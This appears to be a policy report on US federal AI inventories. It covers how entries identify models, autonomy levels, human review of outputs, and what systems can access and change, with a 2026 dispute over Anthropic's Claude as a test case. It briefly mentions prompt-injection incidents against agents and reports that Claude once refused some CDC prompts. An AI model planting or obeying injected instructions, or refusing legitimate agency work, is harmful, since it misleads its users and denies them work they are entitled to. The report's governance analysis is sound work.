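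Security is the best reason for withholding some details, and it applies mainly to actuation access. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, several of them involving prompt injection. An exact list of an agent's accounts, tools and permissions would help an attacker decide what to plant in a document and what to target. A statement that the agent can change a claim's status but can't issue payments would help the attacker much less, but would still help an assessor judge the possible damage. Eight of the 13 developers in the Transparency Index make a similar compromise by describing in general terms how they protect their models from theft. Two of those eight, Anthropic and Google, had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

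## Which model is running

If an entry named the model inside a system, a reader could look up the developer's test results and find other offices that depend on the same model. Britain asks for the model's name and version on its form. OMB has handled the subject differently in each of the last three releases of the US inventory, but it has never included a question asking for the model's name.

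### From free text to a fixed list

In 2023, OMB asked agencies to describe their AI techniques in their own words. Das and colleagues found an answer in 44.4% of entries (about 315 of 710). OMB dropped the question in 2024 and brought it back in 2025 with a fixed list of options, such as classical machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, generative AI and agentic AI. In 2025, 99.3% of entries had an answer.

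The question probably became easier to answer, because an official who bought a face-matching camera can recognise it as computer vision without knowing how it works or asking the vendor. The answers also became less specific. In 2023, some agencies had named convolutional neural networks or regression, which combines weighted factors into an estimate. On the new list, a regression formula and a model made of thousands of decision trees would both count as classical machine learning. An assessor who has the weights can work through the regression formula by hand but needs to test the larger model.

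A fixed list of categories makes entries easier to count. With one, Das and colleagues could show that classical machine learning made up 70.2% of science entries and generative AI made up 58.2% of information technology entries. Getting the same figures for 2023 would have required sorting hundreds of descriptions by hand, and more than half the entries had no description.

The options overlap, though. "Natural language processing" describes the material a system works on, "generative AI" what it produces, and "agentic AI" how it works. The benefits agency's records agent fits all three. OMB labels this field "multiple choice" and some others "select all that apply", so the official apparently has to pick one. The official could truthfully pick "generative AI" for both the records agent and the search tool.

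That label covers a wide range of systems in 2026. It fits a small model that answers questions using an agency's own documents, and MauroGPT, a tool that Idaho National Laboratory is piloting for the engineering of a small nuclear reactor. It also fits Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced for defensive cybersecurity work in April 2026 after briefing senior officials at several agencies. The small model's likely failures include wrong or invented answers. An assessor of Mythos would also want to know who can use it and against which computer systems.

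### What it takes to identify a model

A complete identification has several parts. The table compares them with the questions on the 2025 US form.

| Part | Why an assessor needs it | 2025 US form |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Shows whose documents and tests to look for | Only the vendor's name, and the vendor may not be the developer |
| Family | Gives a rough idea of abilities and known weaknesses | No question |
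| Snapshot | Links the system to the test results for one fixed version | No question |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on new data can change a model's behaviour | One free-text question covers data for training, fine-tuning and evaluation together |
| Host | The company or agency that runs the model may control its filters, see its inputs or replace it | No question, though the name of the system with security authorisation may be a clue |
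| Product around the model | One company's software may run on another company's model | Agencies must list AI embedded in other systems, but need not say whose it is |

Inventory entries often omit even the security authorisation, which can give a clue about the host. Das and colleagues found that only 46.0% of the entries required to answer the 2025 question on authorisation did so. An authorisation can also cover a much larger system, so its name may not identify the AI.

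One family name can cover models with different safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, for national security users, has a monitor that records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. An inventory entry that listed only "Claude" would not have shown which safeguards applied or why the agency was getting refusals.

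The host matters for similar reasons. According to the same order, Anthropic supplies the model that runs on the Pentagon's systems but cannot view the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A customer who uses the developer's own service has a different relationship with the developer, even if the model is the same.

Agencies may also be unable to answer more detailed questions about products they buy. In the early version of the 2024 inventory, Gizmodo found that agencies had no access to the source code for at least 105 uses affecting rights or safety. The Veterans Health Administration was acquiring an algorithm to predict chronic disease, but reported that it was "unclear how the company obtained the data" used to train it. Adding a question about the model would therefore help only if the agency's contract required the vendor to supply the answer.

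### What agencies write in the vendor field

Vendor names are the closest the US file comes to identifying models. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* reproduces this field for the 445 high-impact entries in the 2025 file. The field is filled in for only 115 of them, none from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which accounts for about two-thirds of the blanks. Some blanks may be legitimate, because a system an agency built itself may have no vendor.

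Where officials did give a name, it could refer to almost any part of the system:

- For an identity check by border officers, the field lists Apple and Samsung mobile devices and Logitech cameras. The software that compares the faces may come from someone else.
- For a declassification tool at the State Department, it says "Deloitte", a consulting firm that could have built the tool on any of several models.
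- For an environmental monitoring system at the Savannah River Site, it says "Python", which is a programming language.
- For MauroGPT, it mentions open-source development with one of the laboratory's own centres, but not which open-source model, if any, the team started from.
- For four FBI entries, three of them licence-plate readers, it says "AI Service Provider".

Other answers are more useful. The Social Security Administration wrote "Microsoft / OpenAI" for two tools, one of which helps with vocational assessments in disability cases. This probably identifies the host and the developer, but not which of OpenAI's many models the tools use. Nine entries from the Department of Homeland Security name the Japanese company NEC, in five wordings. In the entry for Mobile Fortify, officials explain that ICE uses NEC's technology through Customs and Border Protection and has no contract with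 NEC.

These nine entries show that several parts of the department depend on one supplier of face recognition. If testers found that an NEC algorithm worked badly on some group of travellers, a reader would know which offices to ask. The entries do not show whether all nine use the same version, and a computer search would have to allow for the different wordings. Still, a free-text field provided information that no option on the list of techniques could have.

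### Testing the inventory on the order against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government needed to know where it was using one company's models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute then went through these stages:

- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing business with it.
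- **3 March:** Hegseth formally made the designation.
- **26 March:** The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily barred agencies from implementing the president's order.
- **27 August:** The same court ruled the measures unlawful and permanently barred the administration from enforcing them, as reported in CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.
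- **25 September:** A federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that this ruling covers the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

After these rulings, the government can no longer enforce the order against civilian agencies, but the Pentagon's restrictions remain in effect. Anthropic said in September that it was considering a further appeal.

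Agencies had posted their inventories about a month before the order, so the records were recent enough for a fair test. Reporters found some uses of Claude in them. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), published on the day of the order, drew on the Office of Personnel Management's inventory, which listed Claude as a pilot. Axios learned of the use at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from earlier news coverage. OMB was still updating the government-wide file at the time. Government Executive counted 25 mentions of Claude in the completed version, mostly from HHS and the State Department.

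Those 25 mentions do not show the full extent of the government's dependence on Claude. None of the 115 high-impact entries with a filled-in vendor field lists Anthropic, but some of the companies listed could have built their products on Claude. The court record shows that federal contractors were supplying products that integrated Claude, and that one Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to keep serving a contract with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA's entry named only the contractor, it would have read the same before and after the switch.

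| How the government used Claude | What a reader of the inventory could find |
|---|---|
| As a product under its own name, as in the personnel office's pilot | The agency, the purpose and the name |
| As a general assistant for staff, as at HHS | The name and the task, if the agency used the form for common commercial products |
| Inside a contractor's service, as at the FDA | At most the contractor's name, unless an official volunteered more |
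| At the Pentagon or in an intelligence agency | Nothing, because neither has to report |
| In an entry withheld from the public | Nothing |

The last row covers few entries. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 24 whose details agencies withheld, 15 of them from NASA. The Pentagon's absence is a much larger gap, because the dispute began there and the president expected its phase-out to take months.

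Agencies seem to have had trouble finding every use. HHS gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025, according to FedScoop, and could disable that service centrally. But on 2 March it was still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The State Department told staff to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor too. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks, which would stop employees from opening Claude but would not stop a vendor's server from sending employees' data to it.

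Contractors had the same problem. Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban’s fallout* (2026) describes companies that feared "traps" in unclear rules about Anthropic's products. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, from the law firm Taft, advised contractors to look for tools built on Claude as well as Claude itself. A security specialist told VentureBeat that companies often don't know which model a vendor's feature uses. She recommended logging which services call a model and where the calls go, since a static list of vendors would miss such features. An agency could log traffic that crosses its own network, but it would need the vendor's cooperation to see calls between the vendor and a model's developer.

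The order also changed which models agencies used, but not necessarily what they used them for. Software engineers at the Treasury Department moved from Claude Code to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and were testing xAI's Grok, a department spokesperson told FedScoop. An inventory entry that named only the task, such as "generating code using AI," or the technique would have stayed accurate even though the model, its developer and its known weaknesses had all changed.

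A search of the inventory could show a use of Claude when the agency had bought it under that name and entered the name on the form. It could not produce a complete list of uses or show that an agency had removed them all. OMB did not design the inventory for recalls, and civil servants with access to contracts and network logs could learn more. But a member of the public who heard of a serious fault in Claude would have had to run the same search and would have got the same results.

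### One hundred uses and one fault

An inventory entry that doesn't name the model makes that system hard to assess. If many entries omit the name, readers also can't tell how many uses might fail together.

Suppose a government has 100 AI uses, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 whether or not the uses share a model, but sharing a model can greatly change the spread around that average.

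If the failures are independent, the variance of the number of failures is np(1 − p), where n is the number of uses and p is the probability that each one fails. Here that is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99, so the standard deviation is about one failure. If all 100 uses depend on one model and can fail only through a fault in that model, either none fails or all do. The variance is then n²p(1 − p) = 99, and the standard deviation is almost ten failures.

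A government could also divide the uses equally among k models. If the models fail independently and each failure stops all of that model's uses, the variance is n²p(1 − p)/k, or 24.75 with four models.

| Arrangement | Expected failures | Variance | Chance of no failures | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent uses | 1 | 0.99 | 36.6% | Less than one in ten million |
| Four models with 25 uses each | 1 | 24.75 | 96.1% | 3.9% |
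| One model for all 100 uses | 1 | 99 | 99% | 1% |

A large failure is more likely with four models than with one, but it will usually affect 25 uses and leave the other 75 working. With one model, the government would see no failures in most years, and it could learn little about its exposure from a record of quiet years. When the model failed, every office would need technical staff, manual replacements and appeals officers at once.

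Real systems fall between these cases, because offices give the same model different instructions, data and human checks. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two uses, the variance in the number of failures is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. This gives the first result when ρ is 0 and the shared-fault result when ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the variance from 0.99 to about 10.8.

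Buying models from different developers may reduce the correlation between their errors less than hoped. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

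The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not an estimate of ρ. The models are also older than those in use now, and leaderboard questions differ from benefits files. But the results give some reason to doubt that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, or that models from four developers pose four independent risks. An inventory that named models would let researchers test this on real uses.

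Sharing a model can still be the better choice. If the 100 offices pooled their testing money and cut the chance of a fault from 1% to 0.2%, the expected number of failures would fall from 1 to 0.2, and the chance of losing every use at once would be 0.2%. One well-known fault is also easier to fix than four obscure ones. Whether these benefits outweigh the risk of a joint failure depends on how well the government could manage without all 100 uses for a while.

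Offices that share a model can also lose it at the same time, even when nothing is wrong with it. Within about a week of the February order, at least ten federal bodies, including the securities regulator and the veterans department, had cut off some or all access to Claude or had told staff to do so. None of them acted because Claude had made a mistake in its work. An agency therefore needs to know who developed its model to plan for continuity, even if thorough testing has found no problems.

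### When the use matters more than the model

A more advanced model does not always mean a riskier use. A simple score can do great harm if officials rely on it to decide who gets money or goes free, while a frontier model that edits a staff newsletter can do little. PATTERN and Hurricane Score both reduced a person to a risk estimate, and officials used such estimates in managing prisoners and immigrants. A wrong estimate would be no less serious for the person because a regression formula produced it.

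The Social Security Administration uses models at different points in processing disability claims. One picks out claims that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available, so that staff can decide them quickly. Others flag decisions with a high likelihood of error for closer review. A claimant may wait longer if the first model misses a strong claim, and may not get the benefit at all if a review model misses a wrongful denial. An assessor would learn more from the error rates and how claimants can appeal than from the name of the technique.

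Older kinds of model have also had serious faults. Gizmodo mentions a racially biased model that the IRS used to choose which taxpayers to audit, and a suicide-prevention algorithm at the Department of Veterans Affairs that gave priority to white men. To find faults like these, an assessor needs to know which factors the model uses, what it predicts and how its errors differ between groups. A version number helps to match this information to the right model, but does not replace it.

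Knowing the model class helps rule out some risks. Prompt injection, for instance, cannot affect a fixed formula that takes in only numbers. The formula's developer can also publish the whole calculation, so an outsider can enter the same figures and check the score. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so an assessor needs repeated tests on the version the agency runs. The name of the model would therefore be useful for the benefits agency's two systems. For a simple score that decides who gets a benefit, the first things to ask for are the formula, the cut-off and the error rates.

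## How much the system does without a person

Error rates measure how often a score or a language model is wrong, but the resulting harm depends partly on whether somebody can stop a wrong output before it takes effect. US agencies had to report roughly this information for one year.

### The question that OMB dropped

For uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety, OMB asked in 2024 whether the AI could carry out a decision or action with a significant impact without direct human involvement. Das and colleagues found that more than 60% of the answers were "no".

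A "no" is hard to interpret because the question combined two conditions, that the AI does something significant and that it does so without a person. An official at the benefits agency could answer "no" for the records agent because a caseworker approves every edit. Another official could answer "no" for an agent that edits records unsupervised because correcting an address isn't significant, in that official's view, although a claimant with the wrong address on file may miss a letter about their benefits. "No" would also be natural for a score that only ranks claims, since a ranking is arguably neither a decision nor an action. A "yes" was more informative because it meant the AI could do something significant on its own.

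OMB removed the question for 2025, along with two related ones. Agencies no longer had to report whether the AI significantly influenced or informed decisions that could harm particular people or groups, or whether people could opt out in favour of a human alternative. The first of these two questions would have covered the ranking score.

OMB's 2025 form adds questions on operator training and fail-safes, but only for deployed high-impact uses. If an agency reports "sufficient and periodic training", a reader learns that people operate the system and that the agency thinks they know enough to interpret and act on its outputs. The reader doesn't learn whether those people see every output, or whether they see it before it takes effect.

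The fail-safe question is also multiple choice, so a "yes" could mean an off switch, a daily limit on edits or a return to manual processing. Even a fully autonomous agent can have an off switch. In the memorandum behind the form, Vought requires a fail-safe only when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices. The same passage requires human oversight, intervention and accountability suitable for high-impact uses, without that qualification. OMB included a question about the fail-safe on the form, but not about the oversight.

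### Why "a human makes the final decision" is not an autonomy level

Agencies often describe oversight by saying that a person makes the final decision. This identifies who is formally responsible, but it could apply to very different arrangements. The person might study a whole file in which the AI's output is one item, or might click through a list of recommendations at the end of a shift. Das and colleagues found that agencies often named who could review or correct an output, but rarely explained how that person weighed it against other evidence.

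An output can also take effect well before the final decision. Suppose the benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month, and 500 of them contain an error that would lead to a wrong payment. Specialists have time to examine 1,000 claims closely. A model scores every claim by how likely it is to contain an error, and the 1,000 with the highest scores go to the specialists. The other 9,000 get a brief check. A caseworker signs all 10,000 decisions.

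| Group | Claims | Faulty claims | Share of faults caught | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, close examination | 1,000 | 300 | 90% | 270 | 30 |
| Low score, brief check | 9,000 | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 500 | 58% | 290 | 210 |

The model helps the agency catch more faults. If the specialists had picked 1,000 claims at random, they would have found about 50 faulty ones, and the agency would have caught about 90 faults in total instead of 290. But six out of seven missed faults are in claims that the specialists never saw because of the score. The specialists also received 700 claims with nothing wrong because of the score, and those claimants may have waited longer for their money.

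The agency could truthfully state that a person made every final decision. It could also accurately report that its specialists catch 90% of the faults they encounter, but that figure would cover only a tenth of the claims. To learn how many faulty claims receive low scores, specialists would have to examine a random sample of low-scoring claims. If they examined 75 a month for a year, they could expect the sample of 900 to contain about 20 faulty claims, enough for a rough estimate of the total.

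Real systems, such as the Social Security Administration's review models, allocate attention in similar ways. In their study of Canada's register, Das and colleagues describe a border agency system that scores the risk of courier packages and an employment insurance system that identifies cases where a recalculation would change nothing. If staff then skip the recalculation, the model's output takes effect without anyone working through the figures.

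### Whether reviewers catch errors

A person who reviews every output may still miss mistakes. According to Das and colleagues, Ben Green's 2022 critique of human-oversight policies for government algorithms raised the concern that such policies often assume reviewers have abilities they lack. Das and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, which found that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their own professional judgement. Such officials may well question an output that looks odd, but they are a poor safeguard against mistakes that they and the model are both inclined to make, such as doubting the same kind of claimant.

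People who approve an agent's actions can also stop paying attention. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents that need a person only to approve actions. They point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to complete a risky task may be about as dangerous as one that needs none. They add that review can make results worse when the information is too complex for the user to follow, because the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

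Lack of time is one reason for weak review. Suppose the records agent makes 600 edits a day and a careful check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 30 hours of work, or four people working seven and a half hours each. If the agency can spare only one person, that person has 45 seconds per edit.

The number of errors that get through is Ne(1 − rc), where N is the number of outputs, e the share that are wrong, r the share that a person reviews and c the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The formula assumes that reviewed outputs are as likely to be wrong as the rest. If 2% of the 600 edits are wrong, there are 12 errors a day:

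| Arrangement | Share reviewed (r) | Share of errors caught (c) | Errors left | Edits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers check everything carefully | 100% | 90% | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| One reviewer checks everything quickly | 100% | 30% | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| One reviewer checks a quarter carefully | 25% | 90% | 9.3 | 2.7 |

The catch rates are invented, but the comparison shows why "a person reviews every edit" is weak evidence by itself. The agency could say this with the rushed reviewer and still let through seven times as many errors as with four careful reviewers.

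Training might help reviewers, but agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 (about 41 of 227), according to Das and colleagues. Most of the uses with established training were at the Department of Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. The Justice Department listed training as in progress for every entry, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) left the question blank for all 94 of its entries. Without VA, the share is about 31%. VA has since completed the field for most of those uses in its own inventory, so the 18.1% describes the government-wide file better than current practice.

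Even the entries with established training did not describe what operators learned about interpreting or overriding an output. Vought's memorandum requires training to be specific to the system and how staff use it, so an agency that complies should be able to describe its training briefly.

Some officials doubt that agencies can keep up human review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports on an October 2026 conference where Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that cutbacks had left the department without the staff and contract support to keep a person in the loop. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back. But he would let agents run without a person only with minimal privileges, on networks that the department had analysed and continuously monitored. At the same event, Ajay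 Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping people in the loop.

Rojas was giving his own view, and Will did not report that the department had dropped review for any particular use. But the problem Rojas described also appears in the inventory. The Agriculture Department justified one use of AI by describing staff as "overburdened by manual document handling", and the Justice Department wrote in another entry that the office had limited staff to read public complaints. An office that adopts AI because it is short of people may also be short of people to check the results. In 2024 OMB asked about the computing resources behind each use, but neither form has a question about the staff time available for review.

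### From driving levels to agent levels

The best-known autonomy scale is SAE J3016, a car industry standard from the Society of Automotive Engineers. Its six levels range from a car that a person drives unaided to one that can drive itself anywhere. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted this scale to AI agents in general. Their levels depend on how many tasks the AI performs and how much it relies on its "principal", usually the person or people directing it. Feng and colleagues instead based their five levels on the user's role.

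| Level | SAE J3016 (driving) | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (agents) | Feng and colleagues (agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | The AI depends entirely on the principal | No such level |
| 1 | One automated function assists the driver | The AI does one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Operator: the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Several functions work together; the driver stays engaged | The AI does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over |
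| 3 | The car drives in certain conditions; the driver must be ready to take control | The AI does most tasks but needs input on critical points | Consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | The car needs no driver in certain conditions | The AI does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Approver: the agent involves the user only when stuck or before consequential actions |
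| 5 | The car needs no driver in any conditions | The AI does all tasks without oversight | Observer: the user can read logs and switch the agent off |

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. A level 4 car needs no help within its permitted conditions, but a level 4 agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme still stops for approval. An inventory that published "level 4" would also have to name the scale.

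Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable an agent is or which tools it has. The benefits agency could run the same records agent at level 4 by requiring approval for each change to a claim's status, or at level 5 by removing the approval step. They also allow the "user" to be another AI agent. A level 4 agent could therefore get all its approvals from software, so "approver" does not necessarily mean a caseworker.

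To measure an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose testing it first without help, then adding more user involvement in each round until it reaches a target accuracy. This would show how much help the agent needs, but an agency may provide less, so the result can't replace information about how staff actually work. They also propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. A certificate would give inventory readers a useful upper limit, though a new tool could invalidate it.

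### How US crash reporting uses the driving levels

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes of vehicles with level 2 driver assistance or with automated driving systems (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles*, 2021). The order grouped driving levels 3 to 5 into a single category, automated driving systems, and did not cover levels 0 and 1.

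NHTSA issued the third amended version of the order on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June. According to a later NHTSA notice, companies must report some crashes within five calendar days of learning about them, and other crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems monthly. The amendment relaxed the rules for level 2, so companies no longer have to report a crash only because the car needed towing, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. They must still report it if someone died or went to hospital, if the car struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deployed. The consumer organisation objected that the Transportation Department should strengthen the programme instead of cutting requirements.

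Even with only two categories, companies made mistakes. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, some reported a level 2 system as an automated driving system, and others did the reverse. These manufacturers and operators were describing their own vehicles on an established scale. Officials describing purchased software on a new scale would probably do no better without detailed instructions and someone to check their answers.

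The regulator also changed how it counts crashes in its charts. It used to go by whether a vehicle was equipped with an automated driving system, and now goes by the type of automation engaged just before the crash. The same distinction matters for office software. When something goes wrong with a product that can edit records unsupervised, an assessor wants to know whether the agency had that setting switched on at the time.

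### Three inventory entries on one scale

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is the easiest of the three to apply to inventory entries, because it covers both AI that performs a single task and agents that run a whole process. Two careful coders using the descriptions from the two studies by Das and colleagues could still disagree about the level of each of these entries.

| Entry | Lower reading | Higher reading | Fact that would settle it |
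|---|---|---|---|
| Nediser, a radiology system at VA | Level 2: a person stays engaged throughout | Level 3: the AI drafts the report and a radiologist makes the critical judgements | Whether the radiologist examines the image before seeing the draft |
| Quick Disability Determinations, at the Social Security Administration | Level 0: the model only estimates a likelihood, and staff do the rest | Level 1: the model does one task alone, choosing claims for fast handling | Whether staff confirm which claims enter the fast group |
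| Electronic SIN Automation, in Canada | Level 1: the AI does one task, checking identity documents | Level 4: the AI completes the whole check in certain circumstances | Whether an officer sees the documents that pass |

How a coder reads Nediser depends partly on which year's entry they use. In 2024 officials compared the system to a trainee radiologist who drafts reports for a senior colleague to review. In 2025 they wrote that it "always requires human in the loop", which tells a reader that a person is involved somewhere but not who reviews the output or what form it takes. Das and colleagues found no stated change to the system itself.

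Coders classifying the disability model would disagree about whether sorting claims counts as a task. An official who thinks of the work as deciding claims would see a tool that gives advice, while someone who runs the office's queue might see a model that has taken over the sorting. The scale has no rule for choosing between these views, but the driving scale rarely needs one because the task is always driving.

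The disagreement over the Canadian system spans three levels. The entry describes the system as verifying identity documents with computer vision "when certain criteria are met". That phrase closely resembles the definition of level 4, but it could also describe a tool that passes every result to an officer. The difference matters because, at level 4, a convincing forgery that met the criteria could get through without any officer seeing it.

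### Questions with checkable answers

Facts about the review would resolve these disagreements more easily than a better definition of each level. Das and colleagues recommend that agencies describe how people oversee a system: when someone reviews an output, what evidence that person has, whether they can reject the output, what training they have had and how much time they get. An auditor could check some of the answers against the system's records. The table gives possible answers for the records agent.

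| Question | Possible answer | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| When does review occur? | A caseworker approves changes to a claim's status before they take effect. Other edits take effect at once, and staff check a sample the next day. | Compare the times of edits and approvals in the log |
| What share of outputs do staff review, and what share of those do they change or reject? | In June, staff reviewed 22% of edits and changed or rejected 3% of those. | Count the reviews and rejections in the log |
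| Can the reviewer refuse? | Yes. The record then stays as it was, and the caseworker needs nobody's permission. | Reject an edit in a test copy of the system, and look for real refusals in the log |

The public could not see the log but could compare an agency's published answers from year to year and with those of other agencies. Whether training is "sufficient", by contrast, depends on the agency's own standard. The question about timing is also easy to answer, and Britain's sample record for school places covers it in a few words.

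The share of rejected outputs needs more careful interpretation because it depends on the reviewers as well as the system. In the example of the 600 edits, four careful reviewers would reject 1.8% and one rushed reviewer would reject 0.6%. A reader who saw only the lower figure might conclude that the agent was more accurate, although it made the same 12 errors a day in both cases. A careful second check of a random sample, including edits that the first reviewer had approved, would reveal the difference in review quality.

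An agency would also have to define "review". In the example of the 10,000 claims, an agency that counted signatures would report that staff reviewed 100% of claims, and one that counted close examinations would report 10%.

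## What the system can reach and change

A mistake that a reviewer misses does less harm if the system can only show it on a screen than if it can write it into a file or send it to a claimant. None of the last three US forms has a question about what a system can change (its actuation access).

### Six kinds of access

The benefits agency could give an AI system any of the following kinds of access.

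| Kind | Example | Why a mistake may be hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | The search tool opens a case file to answer a question | The agency can't take information back once the wrong person has seen it |
| Writing records | The records agent changes a claim's status | Staff may have made other decisions from the false record before anyone restores the old one |
| Sending messages | An agent tells a claimant by email that a claim has ended | The claimant may act on the message before a correction arrives |
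| Running code | An agent writes and runs a script that merges duplicate files | One script can alter thousands of records in seconds |
| Spending money | An agent issues an emergency payment | The agency has to recover the money from whoever received it |
| Moving equipment | An agent runs the sorting machine in the mailroom | Injuries and physical damage can be permanent |

Read access belongs in the table, even though it doesn't let a system change anything, because it determines what information the system could pass on. A tool that can read every case file becomes much riskier once it can also send email.

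One kind of access can also produce the effects of another. The records agent has no permission to pay anyone, but it can stop payments by marking a claim as withdrawn, because the payment software acts on the claim's status. An assessor who saw only the agent's own permissions would miss this.

Some tools are hard to place in a single row. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes narrow-purpose tools, such as one that only transfers cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools, such as one that controls a computer through mouse clicks. An agent with a general-purpose tool may be able to do most of what a person could do on the same computer.

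### Access and autonomy are separate facts

Because autonomy depends on configuration and not on tools, either fact can change while the other stays the same.

| | A person starts or approves each action | The system runs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Can only read case records** | The search tool looks through files when a caseworker asks a question | A monitor scans payment records overnight and lists unusual ones for staff to examine in the morning |
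| **Can change case records** | A drafting tool writes decision letters, but adds each one to the file only after a caseworker approves it | The records agent corrects addresses and changes claim statuses with no approval step |

If the agency reported only that a person starts or approves every action, a reader could not tell the search tool from the drafting tool. If the approval step failed, perhaps because a reviewer was rushed or somebody changed a setting, the drafting tool could put wrong letters into every file its account can edit, whereas the search tool's account has no permission to edit anything.

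Access thus limits the damage a system can do directly, while autonomy affects how easily it could do that damage. The monitor is as autonomous as the records agent but has much less power. If it went wrong one night, it would miss suspicious payments or list innocent ones. Listing an innocent payment could still hurt a claimant, but only if staff opened an investigation.

Different people may control a system's approval settings and its account permissions. For example, a team leader might be able to turn off approvals, while only an IT administrator can change what the system's account may edit. Neither would necessarily tell the official who fills in the inventory.

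### How a system gets its permissions

Software usually needs an account to open an agency's records, just as an employee does. An administrator can create a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program, and give it a role such as "read case files". An agent can instead use the account of the employee it is working for, and it can then often open and change whatever that employee can. A service account makes it easier to keep the agent's permissions narrow and to tell its edits from staff edits in the log. When an agent uses employees' accounts, it can open and change more for a supervisor than for a trainee.

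A connector is a ready-made link between an AI product and another service, such as email or file storage, but it is rarely the only way for the product to reach that service. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a tool made for that purpose if the user enables it, through a browser tool if the user supplies a login, or through a tool that runs code if the user supplies an access token. A list of enabled connectors would include only the first route.

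Many products now add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A developer publishes an MCP server, a small program that offers one or more tools to any agent that connects to it. Stein found 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers, or about nine per server. Only 36% of the tools change anything, but 58% of the servers have at least one tool that does. Someone who connects a server to let an agent look things up may therefore also give the agent the ability to make changes, unless they turn those tools off.

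### How access grows under an unchanged entry

Suppose the benefits agency's search tool starts the year with read-only access, and its inventory entry lists two functions, summarising case files and answering staff questions. In spring the agency switches the tool from a service account to each caseworker's own account, so that it shows caseworkers only the files they are allowed to see. In summer the agency lets caseworkers correct addresses without a supervisor, and the tool gains the same permission. In autumn the supplier adds an email connector and an administrator enables it. Each change has a sensible reason, and nobody has proposed a new use of AI. The entry is still accurate, but the tool can now edit records and email claimants.

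Suppliers add connectors to existing products. Stein notes that a developer published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its Claude app in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. An organisation that already used either product could give it calendar access without adopting a new product. An agency that had already entered "Y" and a product name on OMB's form for common commercial products would have had nothing to change.

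Agents may increasingly write their own tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the MCP servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. People still appear to have started and published most of these servers, but an agent that can run code can also write a tool for the task at hand. The agent's account and network settings would still limit what that tool could reach, though an administrator's list of approved tools would be out of date.

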